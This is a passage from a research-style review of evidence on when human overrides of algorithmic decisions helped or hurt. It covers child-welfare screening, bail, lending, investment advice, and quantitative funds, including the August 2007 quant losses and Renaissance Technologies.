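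Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all "mandatory" calls for investigation, and 57% of those labelled that way only because of the fault. So they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and at most 34% of the correct ones, a much smaller difference. At lower scores, overestimates had little effect on their decisions.

A screener who never looked at the score would also appear to be correcting its mistakes. However, the tool did change what screeners did. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The rate was about the same whatever score was on the screen, even a very low one. Perhaps using the tool had taught them what to look for in the records.

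The fault was unusually easy to catch because screeners could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information that the model was missing. Screeners would not have this advantage over a model that misjudged a family despite having all the right data. These screeners had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, so we can learn little from it about how often correctly calculated scores were wrong about children.

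Officials in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. According to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, and were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The hotline screeners, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low.

### Effects on racial disparities

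After Allegheny County introduced the tool, screeners investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children than before. This comparison mixes the effect of the score with the effect of screeners departing from it. Isolating the second effect requires comparing screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Later research on child welfare suggests that caseworkers' overrides may reduce racial disparities.

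Judges' discretion has had mixed effects in bail decisions. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that Kentucky's lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Summarising a still earlier version, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

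In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct more equally than the algorithm did. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so that court did not have to choose between accuracy and fairness when deciding whose overrides to encourage.

### Why overrides helped some organisations more than others

The hotline screeners could draw on a conversation and a database, whereas the bail judges worked mostly from a report that included the algorithm's own inputs. That may be why so few of the judges had anything useful to add. But private information doesn't guarantee better decisions. Hiring managers normally meet the applicants, yet those who most often overruled the test hired worse people. Interviews produce a lot of information that has no bearing on how long someone will stay.

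Merchants also get better feedback than bail judges. A merchant can usually find out how a product sold, but a bail judge can learn only from the people she released, and when one of them is rearrested, the new case generally goes to a colleague. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who later got into trouble. This might teach judges which facts matter, but they would still hear only about their lenient mistakes, which could make them harsher. Even with good feedback, the merchants lost money on mature products.

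Limited capacity may have kept the screeners from being too cautious. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it lacked the capacity to investigate more. A screener who sends an investigator to one family to protect herself leaves less time for another. Judges, by contrast, can set money bail for as many defendants as they like.

Finally, some overrides look like mistakes only because of what the researchers measured. Kesavan and Kushwaha measured profit, which was what the retailer cared about, but in the hiring study a manager who chose an excellent worker likely to leave within a year would have seemed to choose badly. The bail measure fits the judges' legal duty fairly well, because the law in that city requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct. It would not work for sentencing, where judges may pursue several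 aims and a departure from the risk score could serve any of them. Even for bail, it leaves out the effects of jail on the defendant, who may lose a job and is more likely to plead guilty.

The hotline score measured only one of the things that screeners had to consider. A screener might think a high score was accurate and still decide not to refer the call for investigation because a colleague had visited the family the week before. This would count as an override in the records, even though she agreed with the score.

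## Field experiments in lending and investment advice

People who often override a model may differ in many ways from people who rarely do, which makes court and company records hard to interpret. Some lenders have avoided this problem by randomly assigning who could adjust the model, or whether a person or a machine handled an application. Randomising makes the groups comparable, although it doesn't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

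### A slider for credit limits

A supplier that delivers goods now and lets the customer pay later is lending to that customer. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 such lenders, averaging about 7,000 customers each. The lenders bought credit scores from a platform called Credit2B, which Costello advised. The platform's neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time, and the platform then recommended a credit limit.

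Many lenders needed the platform's report as paperwork to approve a loan, so departing from its recommendation was awkward. In November 2018 the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the limit in the report, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer.

Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average in both groups. That gap grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved money towards customers with lower scores.

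Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. The chance that a debt would go to a collection agency also fell more. The gains came from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with an account. Costello and colleagues think this is because modern models can already use what such companies make public. But companies without social media may also be smaller or more old-fashioned, and the researchers had not registered these comparisons in advance.

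Discretion made payment worse among customers who borrowed from many suppliers. Yet total orders grew by 68% more for lenders with the slider, so some lenders may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win sales. The order figures cover each lender's whole business and don't identify which customers placed the extra orders. If the contested customers placed them, judging overrides only by late payment would count profitable ones as mistakes.

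Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It also covered only two months, and a "default" usually meant a bill up to 30 days late. A generous credit limit could take longer than two months to lead to serious losses.

### Underwriters against a machine

A large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about two million applications, which led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's made 2.7 percentage points more. The machine charged 0.44 points more interest, and its default rate was 1.6 points lower. These figures are per loan, so they don't show which method earned more in total, as the underwriters'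 lower interest rates may have attracted more borrowers.

The wish to win business seems to explain part of the gap between the underwriters' loans and the machine's. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and this lender had stricter terms for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, underwriters could still offer risky borrowers a competitive rate. They favoured loans in this range, gave them lower rates and accepted riskier borrowers. After three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' and earned 28% more profit.

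The machine's advantage was also larger for loans whose outcome was hard to predict, such as those to people with low credit scores and heavy debts. Such outcomes can be just as hard for a person to predict, unless she has information that the machine lacks.

These results and those of the slider experiment come from different comparisons, so both can be true even though they seem to contradict each other. The car lender's underwriters worked without the machine, whereas the suppliers began with a machine's recommendation and changed it where they wanted to. Someone who makes more mistakes than a model when working alone can still improve its results by overriding it in the right cases, but the car lender did not test having underwriters adjust the model's decisions.

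The suppliers and underwriters also differed in their knowledge and incentives. A supplier sees a customer's orders every month, may know the owner, and loses its own money if the customer doesn't pay. The underwriters handled applications from more than 4,000 dealerships and had reason to care about winning the bid. So the suppliers were more likely to have useful private information, and the underwriters were more likely to misuse their discretion.

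### Showing the officer more, or less

The value of an override may also depend on what the system shows the person making it. Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu tested this with loan officers in a field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that only some officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Showing officers these factors is a milder treatment than telling them to disagree, although the university presents the study as a case for scepticism.

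Officers who saw the algorithm's main factors did not override it much more often, but they chose their overrides better. They were more likely to step in when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing her steady income and clean repayment record among its main factors. An officer can spot such a contradiction in seconds, which may be why these explanations helped when many others have not. Because the algorithm was already very accurate, the improvement came from a small number of cases, and officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

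The officers rejected fewer good applicants, with no significant rise in approvals that ended in default. Lu counts this as a gain in fairness because a wrongful rejection harms someone who would have repaid. This kind of fairness differs from equal treatment of groups such as men and women, which could get worse even as wrongful rejections fell overall.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested the effect of showing people less of an AI's output. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, and paid ten cents for each correct answer. Some participants saw no AI output, some saw the AI's full risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. Participants shown only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than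 those with no AI output. They also decided about 7% faster than people with the full score. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did not work as well.

Removing information can improve decisions when specialists give the AI's score too little weight. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, and that wrong approvals and wrong denials cost the lender the same. The right decision is to approve, but a specialist who gives the score too little weight may deny the loan because something in the file bothers her. If she sees only "above 50%", she may approve, because that range also includes applicants with a 95% chance and so sounds more favourable than 55%.

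The coarser signal works by getting people to follow the AI, and these specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. A loan officer who knows why a shopkeeper's debts grew does have such information. She needs to know whether the model put his chance of repaying at 48% or at 10%, which she can't tell from "below 50%", because her information could reasonably reverse the first rejection but perhaps not the second. Coarser signals may not help everyone who lacks such information either. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a fact-checking experiment with online participants in which they brought no benefit over the full score.

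### A score can make people work harder

In the model by Athey and colleagues, people put in less effort when an AI can find the answer for them. A trial in Colombia found that a score made people work harder.

BancaMia, a Colombian bank, makes loans that average less than $1,300, mostly to businesses with no audited accounts, so its loan officers gather the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Economists call this *soft information*, meaning that it is hard for anyone but the person who collected it to verify. Impressions of a borrower's honesty also count. A model can still use soft information once somebody writes it down. BancaMia's credit score, for example, used officers' ratings of how well organised a business was.

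The loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists decide on each application as a committee. If they can't agree, they refer the case to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information, and both are expensive. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, randomly assigned 1,421 applications at eight branches to three procedures. Committees saw no score for some applications and saw the score from the start for others. For the rest, they had to make a provisional decision, knowing that they would see the score immediately afterwards.

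Committees left 11% of applications undecided when they had no score. Scores cut that share by more than 40%, and committees that had them spent about 45 seconds (16%) longer on each application. The bank calculated the score from the file the committee already had, so it added no new information.

Committees that had to wait for the score improved mostly before they saw it. Their rate of reaching a decision rose by 3.9 percentage points at the provisional stage and by 5.2 points in the end, so about three-quarters of the gain came from knowing that a score was coming. They almost never reversed a provisional decision after seeing the score.

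Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why this happened. Pay did not depend on the score. An officer may hesitate to exaggerate the prospects of a friend's business if the other members are about to see the score. Members may also reveal more of what they know, or feel safer deciding a difficult case when a score could help justify the decision later. Each of these would change the discussion even if nobody learned anything from the score itself.

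The extra decisions do not seem to have been careless. During the trial, the default rate on new loans fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to similar branches without scores, although the evidence for this drop is fairly weak. Returns rose by 1.5 points. Lending would more likely have got worse if committees had deferred to the score and ignored their soft information.

This does not necessarily contradict the theory of people "falling asleep at the wheel". BancaMia's committees still made the decisions, and with the score, their colleagues and managers could easily notice a poor evaluation. If the score had made the decisions instead, it might have had the opposite effect.

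By the third month, the committees were reaching decisions as often on applications without a score as on those with one, apparently because they had learned to estimate the score from the file. The figures above therefore underestimate the score's full effect.

### More acceptance, but not more accuracy

A bank may put a person in charge of an AI's advice to improve the advice or to make customers more willing to take it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, at a large German savings bank that was considering personal loans as an investment for its customers.

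In one experiment, 27 bankers each assessed ten past loans, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. They had the final say on whether to recommend investing, and earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average, the bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Their changes did not detectably improve accuracy, though a study this small could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

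The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. They decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then made a second set of choices after receiving advice. A lottery determined which customers were paid for their choices. Customers followed advice from "a banker working with AI" 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone. The advice sometimes differed between the groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, 79% of choices matched the advice when it came from the banker working with AI, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone.

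A third group received the banker's advice with no mention of AI, and followed it about as often. This suggests that customers were responding to the banker rather than to the idea that people and machines work well together. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to emotional trust, and found no sign that people followed the banker because they expected more accurate advice.

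The extra trust raised customers' earnings. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker's advice earned about 45% more than those with the AI's. But this gain depended on the quality of the advice, and both sources were right on seven of the ten loans. Suppose a banker's involvement leads customers to follow 150 more of every 1,000 recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. If 70% of the recommendations are right, customers make 105 decisions better and 45 worse. If only 40% are right, they make 60 better and 90 worse.

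The banker's involvement would therefore make a bad model more harmful unless she also caught its errors. Vanguard's advisers similarly kept clients in a service whose investments they hardly affected. To find out whether its human check works, a bank has to measure the accuracy of the advice separately, because customers' willingness to follow the advice is weak evidence that anyone has checked it properly.

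### Why one lender brought people back

The lender in Zhejiang that handed its decisions to a model in 2021 brought back loan officers because of a government cap on interest rates, not because the model had begun to predict badly. Under the cap, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the model rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. Suppose that borrowers who default repay nothing, and ignore the lender's other costs. A one-year loan at 25% interest breaks even when the borrower has a 20% chance of default, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the cap is 15%, the lender loses money on anyone whose risk is above about 13%.

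The lender hired new officers, who hold a half-hour online meeting with each applicant before deciding. They often overruled the model, which had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved in 2024.

Whether the officers' judgement raised profit depends on the interest rates assumed for applications that the model wanted to reject. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues estimated that the model would have earned 13,377 yuan per loan, slightly more than the officers' 13,153. This assumes that every borrower would have accepted the model's interest rate, even the very high rates it set for applications it wanted to reject. The later version uses an average rate for those applications, which lowers the model's estimated profit to 12,109 yuan per loan and turns a small loss from human judgement into a gain.

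In the December version, the officers' decisions beat the model's on 52% of loans, and the typical difference was close to zero. The average was a loss of 0.5% of the loan amount because the worst decisions lost so much. Compared with the model's decisions, the worst 1% lost at least 27% of the loan amount, while the best 1% gained at least 11%. This lender might therefore benefit more from a second look at its riskiest overrides than from small improvements to ordinary ones.

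### Soft information, pay and feedback

Soft information was most useful when the Zhejiang officers overruled the model's recommendation to reject a loan. They made better decisions on those loans when their notes mentioned family support or explained a lawsuit. In one pending case, for example, the applicant was the plaintiff. When the model had recommended approval, family support mattered less and an explained lawsuit made no detectable difference. The suppliers with the slider likewise gained only where public information was scarce. In both settings, discretion helped most when a person could supply a fact the model didn't have.

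A busy officer may hear a decisive fact in a meeting and still fail to see its importance. The Zhejiang officers did worse by about 1.4% of the loan amount when the borrower also owed money to other institutions, and by about 0.7% when the officers had little experience of the borrower's industry. They also did slightly worse at busy times and just before dinner. Together, complexity and fatigue explained more of the variation in the officers' results than soft information did.

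Pressure to approve more loans made officers' discretionary decisions worse. The Zhejiang lender displayed each officer's progress on a large screen, and the number of approvals affected bonuses. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues did worse by about 0.7% of the loan amount, and loans approved in the last working hour on Friday did worse by about 0.6%. The car underwriters faced a similar temptation just below the 125% limit. Agarwal and Ben-David likewise attributed loan officers' neglect of soft information to pay by volume.

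Paying staff for loan volume may do less damage when repayment also counts. BancaMia's committees earned bonuses that rose with the number and size of their loans but also depended on how well the loans performed. The Zhejiang lender adopted a similar scheme in July 2024, basing half of each officer's evaluation on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate of loans approved over the previous 12 months.

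After the change, officers' notes on soft information were associated with larger gains over the model, and harm from home-town ties and Friday afternoons was no longer detectable. But officers who lagged behind their colleagues still did worse, and complex files and fatigue did more harm than before, perhaps because the new system required more careful thought. The researchers compared two periods without a control group and excluded loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more loans from the later period.

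The new evaluation gave officers both a reason to care about defaults and a record to learn from, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. An officer who sees that borrowers with a certain excuse keep defaulting can stop believing the excuse. But she never learns which of the applicants she rejected would have repaid, so like a bail judge, she may become too cautious. BancaMia gets some of this missing information by making very small loans to people it considers likely to default and seeing who repays.

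## Fund managers who intervene in trading models

A fund manager who overrules a trading model can later estimate what the model would have earned, because share prices are public whether or not the fund trades. A lender, by contrast, never learns how a rejected applicant would have repaid. Funds keep their trading records confidential, however, so most of what outsiders know about these interventions comes from surveys, simulations and the memories of people who took part.

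### Where people can step in

A quantitative fund uses mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. *Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* (Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas, 2008) divides this process into three parts. The input system supplies data and rules. The forecasting engine predicts each share's return and risk. The portfolio construction engine turns those forecasts into holdings. The fund might buy the 10% of shares with the highest forecast returns and *short* the 10% with the lowest, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

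A fund manager can intervene at any stage. She can correct a faulty figure before it reaches the model, change a forecast, or cancel an order the model has produced. She can also shrink every position at once, which keeps the model's ranking of the shares and reduces only how much the fund can gain or lose.

Fabozzi and his co-authors surveyed 31 asset managers in the United States and Europe for the research arm of the CFA Institute, a professional body for the investment industry. Two-thirds had model-driven processes that left people only 5 to 10% discretion. Of the respondents, 68% disagreed that the most effective process combines quantitative tools with a human overlay, while 26% agreed. One head of quantitative investment said the goal was to put the firm's insights into the model and "never override the model".

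These opinions are almost two decades old, and many came from people who ran quantitative funds. But most of the consultants and fund-rating firms the researchers interviewed also thought an overlay added nothing. The managers were evenly split on whether the industry was moving towards full automation, with 38% on each side.

### Overlay and oversight

The participants distinguished an *overlay*, where someone changes the model's forecast, from *oversight*, where someone checks the forecast against reality. One manager told Fabozzi and colleagues that an overlay "is additive and can be detrimental; oversight is neither". In this industry, an overlay can be a one-off change to a single share's forecast or a standing adjustment of the kind that bank supervisors regulate.

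Oversight usually meant reading the list of proposed trades and checking whether the numbers made sense. Managers looked hardest at large positions and at companies in the news. If a takeover rumour had broken that morning and the model had no data on it, they could cancel the order. Some firms had software to scan the news and flag such companies.

Cancelling an order changes the portfolio, as changing a forecast does, so oversight in this sense still involves overrides. But the overseer acts on a specific fact that the model lacks, like Meehl's broken leg, whereas someone applying an overlay may simply disagree with the model's forecast without having new information. The claim that oversight can't do harm is too strong, because by the time a manager reads the bad news, the share price may already reflect it, and the cancelled trade might have made money.

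Supporters of overlays said some information is hard to put into a model. One described a model that recommends shares in a German bank when the firm's analyst knows that German banks have invested heavily in American subprime mortgages. Another firm's staff read the footnotes in company accounts. But the same source doubted that the analysts were good enough to add much, calling the industry "pretty mediocre".

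A fund can also combine the model's forecast with the analyst's by a fixed rule, instead of letting the analyst overwrite the model's. If the model expects a share to return 6% and the analyst expects 2%, and the fund gives the model three times the analyst's weight, the combined forecast is 5%. This is the same Bayesian logic as in the robo-advice model. The weight is hard to choose. Fabozzi and colleagues point out that Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine a judgement with data, but not a way to put a number on a hunch about a rare event, which is when an analyst's opinion would be most valuable.

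One consultant preferred to find out why the model was performing badly and improve it, rather than change its output. That correction applies to every later trade, but it takes time, and in a market crisis a manager may have only hours.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds suddenly lost large sums, although the wider stock market had barely moved when the losses began. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple, similar strategy, because the researchers had no access to the funds' records. Each day the strategy buys American shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts an equal value of those that did better. It makes money when prices that have moved too far come back, and a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect it.

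The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. The standard deviation of its daily return in 2006 had been only 0.52%.

Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund sold out of a similar portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its selling pushed down the shares it owned, and buying back the shares it had shorted pushed those up. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money on both their holdings and their shorts. Many then cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction. By Friday the selling had ended and prices rebounded.

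Suppose a fund begins Tuesday with $100 million of its own capital, and holds $100 million of shares and $100 million of short positions. One manager keeps these positions all week, and another halves them after Wednesday's close. Many funds had also borrowed heavily. The strategy's profitability had fallen so far that by 2006 a fund needed leverage of nearly eight to one to match its 1998 returns. At eight to one, the same capital supports $400 million on each side, so every gain and loss is four times as large. The table gives the fund's capital in millions of dollars, ignoring trading costs.

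| Close of trading | $100m a side, held | $100m a side, halved | $400m a side, held | $400m a side, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Wednesday 8 August | 96.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Thursday 9 August | 93.2 | 94.6 | 72.6 | 78.3 |
| Friday 10 August | 99.1 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 90.2 |

Halving the positions cost the first fund about $1.5 million and the leveraged fund about $6 million, so on these figures both should have held on. But suppose the leveraged fund's lenders will close it down if its capital falls below $75 million. A manager who held on has $72.6 million on Thursday night, so the lenders sell her positions and she misses Friday's rebound. A manager who halved never falls below $78.3 million and ends the week with $90.2 million. The first fund, with its smaller positions, is never close to the limit, so it doesn't have this reason to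 cut.

Khandani and Lo describe the cuts that funds made after Wednesday's losses as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". They were prudent for each fund but disastrous because so many funds made them at once. A fund that sells in a crisis can make other funds' models perform worse, whereas a loan officer who overrides a model doesn't make other lenders' customers less likely to repay. Khandani and Lo could not tell whether the first sales, on Tuesday, were forced. They may have been a voluntary precaution by managers who were worried about the mortgage market and did not realise how many others held the same shares.

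They also stress that their account is tentative and rests on one very simple strategy. Real funds held different shares, and trading costs in such a week could have made halving more expensive than the table suggests.

If their account is right, the models' forecasts of returns held up much better that week than their estimates of risk. Prices recovered, as the strategy predicted. But a risk estimate based on past prices could not reflect the danger of many funds selling the same portfolio, because that had not happened before. A manager could therefore have had good reason to trust her model's choice of shares but hold fewer of them. One participant in the 2008 survey allowed overlays only on risk, never on the model's forecasts. A risk model can also change for the worse, as JPMorgan's did in 2012.

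### What Renaissance did

The best-known intervention of that week was at Renaissance Technologies, the Long Island firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Its Medallion fund, open almost exclusively to employees, has one of the best investment records in history. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* (2016) reported that Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, in a few days. Its executives were "on the verge of capitulating" and selling when the market rebounded, and the fund finished the year up 85.9%. By this account, the executives learned not to "mess with the models".

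Gregory Zuckerman, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives a different account in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. According to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), the book says that Simons decided to sell more of the firm's shares until the market settled. Some people later complained that the firm would have gained more if he had not overridden the system. Simons replied, "I'd make the same decision again."

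Peter Brown, who ran Renaissance's trading with Robert Mercer at the time and later became chief executive, described the episode in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). He flew back from holiday to find Simons, Mercer and the head of risk control in Simons's office. Simons was frightened and wanted to cut the firm's positions sharply. The model, however, was predicting larger gains than Brown had ever seen. He concluded that other funds were dumping similar positions and driving prices to absurd levels, and argued that Renaissance should hold its positions or add to them. He lost the argument three to one. The firm kept cutting, though more slowly because of his objections, and then the market came "roaring back".

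Brown and Zuckerman therefore agree that Renaissance did sell, and Brown was in the room. Bloomberg relied on more than two dozen interviews, but the firm's executives declined to comment. Brown was speaking 16 years later about an argument in which events had proved him right, so he may remember his own part too favourably, but he had no obvious reason to invent the sales.

The difference matters because people have drawn a general rule from Bloomberg's version. The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson*, an investment blog post about the report, advises most investors never to give in during a sudden loss, but says a fund with borrowed money must also think about survival. Even an investor with no debts can be wrong to stick with a strategy if it has stopped working.

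Brown said the lesson was to keep enough money in reserve to "just hang on". A fund with reserves can keep following its model through a week like that one. Simons later told Brown that Brown had been so bold only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. If so, Brown might have advised more caution had the decision been his alone.

### Judging an intervention

Renaissance had faced a similar choice in March 2000, when internet shares collapsed. Beforehand, the head of risk control had told Brown that the firm's NASDAQ positions worried him. Brown answered that the computer knew what it was doing. The firm then took large losses on three consecutive days, and Brown offered to resign. A manager who learned only from results would conclude from 2000 that she should listen to the risk officer, which is the opposite of what she would conclude from 2007.

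The result of one intervention depends heavily on luck. If Friday 10 August had brought another loss as large as Thursday's, the leveraged fund that held its positions would have had $61.2 million left and the one that halved them $72.6 million. Halving on Wednesday would then have looked wise, although the manager would have had the same information when she decided. It would be fairer to judge her decision by what she knew about the cause of the losses, how likely further losses seemed, and whether the fund could survive them.

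Renaissance now has a rule against interfering with its trading systems, but Brown told Goldman Sachs in an interview that the firm occasionally cuts back when the model doesn't properly reflect the risk of something happening in the world. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, the firm saw trades at absurd prices and long delays in its price data, and stopped trading for a while. Stopping was oversight in the survey participants' sense, because the model's inputs were visibly faulty.

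In the autumn of 2008, two executives from a firm that held some of Renaissance's money visited to say that the money was safe. Simons reasoned that they would not have asked for the meeting unless they were in serious trouble, and Renaissance withdrew its money. The other firm soon disappeared. Simons was using private information that a model of share prices would be unlikely to contain.

Funds could judge their interventions more systematically by keeping a *shadow portfolio*, a record of what the model would have held and earned without intervention. This largely avoids the selective-labels problem, although the record can't be exact for a big fund, whose own trades move prices. In the 2008 survey, several firms that combined models with human judgement planned to measure which of the two was adding value.

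Even with this record, a fund may need a long time to learn whether its interventions help. Suppose they add 1 percentage point a year on average, and the yearly gap between the real and shadow portfolios has a standard deviation of 4 points. After n years, the standard error of the average gap is 4/√n points. A common test for ruling out luck requires the average to be at least twice its standard error, which would take 64 years.

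A fund that cancels hundreds of separate trades a year can learn faster, because each cancellation is a small test of the overseer's judgement. Decisions to shrink the whole portfolio in a crisis are far rarer. Brown's interview covers four market crises between 2000 and 2010, far too few to show whether he or Simons had the better judgement.

### Comparing whole funds

Because few records of overrides are available, researchers have compared funds run by computers with funds run by people. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) analysed data from 1996 to 2014 on more than 9,000 hedge funds. They classed a fund as systematic if its description contained any word from a list that included "algorithm", "computer" and "statistical", and as discretionary otherwise.

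The returns below exclude the part that came from well-known sources, such as a general rise in share prices. Among funds that trade shares, systematic funds earned 1.1% a year and discretionary funds 1.2%. Among macro funds, which bet on things like currencies, interest rates and whole markets, systematic funds earned 4.9% and discretionary funds 1.6%. But the systematic macro funds' returns were about twice as volatile. Their return per unit of risk was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the discretionary ones. The difference in returns between the two groups of macro funds could have been chance.

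Harvey and colleagues conclude that investors have no good reason to avoid systematic funds. At the end of 2014, these made up 31% of hedge funds but managed only 26% of the money. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as an explanation, although some investors had made a different complaint to them, that such funds were hard to understand. The researchers also had an interest in the answer, since Harvey advised Man Group, a large fund manager, and his three co-authors had all worked for AHL, its systematic trading business.

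The study can't show whether overriding a model helps, because it compares different funds with different strategies. Measuring the effect of overrides would require comparing the same model's results with and without human changes. A fund in the systematic group might still let its managers cancel trades, and many discretionary managers use models. The word "quant" appeared more often in descriptions of discretionary funds than of systematic ones.

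More recent research on AI also doesn't show what happened when a manager rejected a model's trade. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that hedge funds using AI to make predictions and trading signals did better than other funds at first. NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), puts the advantage at about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017, with no detectable advantage afterwards. AI funds also earned about 0.35 points a month more than other funds run by the same firm, a comparison that rules out some differences between firms as the explanation.

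The fading advantage of trading models is a problem for any rule against interfering with them. A manager who sees two poor years can't easily tell whether her model has been unlucky or other traders have caught up with it, and leaving it alone through the losses is right only if it has been unlucky.

The AI funds' returns were also less correlated with one another (0.02 on average) than those of other funds with similar strategies (0.12). That makes a repeat of August 2007 seem less likely among them, but correlations from ordinary months may not reliably predict how returns move in a week when many funds have to sell.

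### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Fund managers still disagree about how far to trust their models. BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Quant investing in 2026* advises managers to trust a thoroughly tested model and avoid "emotional intervention" when markets are under stress. Under this approach, people interpret the model's outputs and check that they make economic sense. The firm sells quantitative funds and presents this advice as a philosophy rather than a research finding.

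The advice depends on sound tests. Funds usually test a strategy on past prices, but this can mislead when the model is a large language model, because it may have learned what happened next from its training text. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by a teacher of finance and machine learning, describes research in which such strategies seemed to earn extraordinary returns on old data. On data from after the models' training ended, the best performers' returns fell by half or more, and many strategies earned returns indistinguishable from zero. A manager who insisted on a second test with new data would have caught this before risking any money.

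Some managers want to test a model and also understand each position it takes. Martin Lueck of Aspect, who helped to pioneer systematic trading, said in April 2026 that he was reluctant to rely on a model when he could not explain why it held its positions. Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading* contrasts him with Cliff Asness, the founder of the fund manager AQR, who has been more willing to follow signals that people can't fully interpret.

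Asness's approach may earn more if the best signals are ones nobody can explain, but it makes the survey participants' kind of oversight harder. Suppose a model orders an airline's shares because oil got cheaper, and the oil price then jumps overnight. A manager who knows the reason for the order can cancel it before the market opens, but one who doesn't may have to wait for losses. In August 2007, large losses were a poor guide to whether the forecasts were still good.

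## Interviews, observation and inquiries on the politics of adopting models

A record of overrides can't show whether anyone looked at the system's output. Suppose a tool advises judges to order a background report on certain defendants before sentencing them, and it flags 40 of the next 100. Even if both ignore the tool, a judge who orders a report on everyone will seem to follow all 40 recommendations, and a colleague who never orders one will seem to override all 40. To find out whether judges used the tool, researchers have to ask them or watch them work. This fieldwork can also reveal who gained authority when an organisation adopted a system, and whose skill lost value.

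### Adopted and ignored

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered such a tool in 2010, and the courts introduced it in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as seven probation officers and current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. The commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

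The tool adds up points for things like age and past convictions to estimate the risk that a defendant will be convicted again. An early version showed judges the score and how the defendant compared with others. The commission removed both after receiving more than 100 public submissions, which were mostly hostile and often about racial bias. The final version prints the same label, "Additional Information", on a form for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for those in between.

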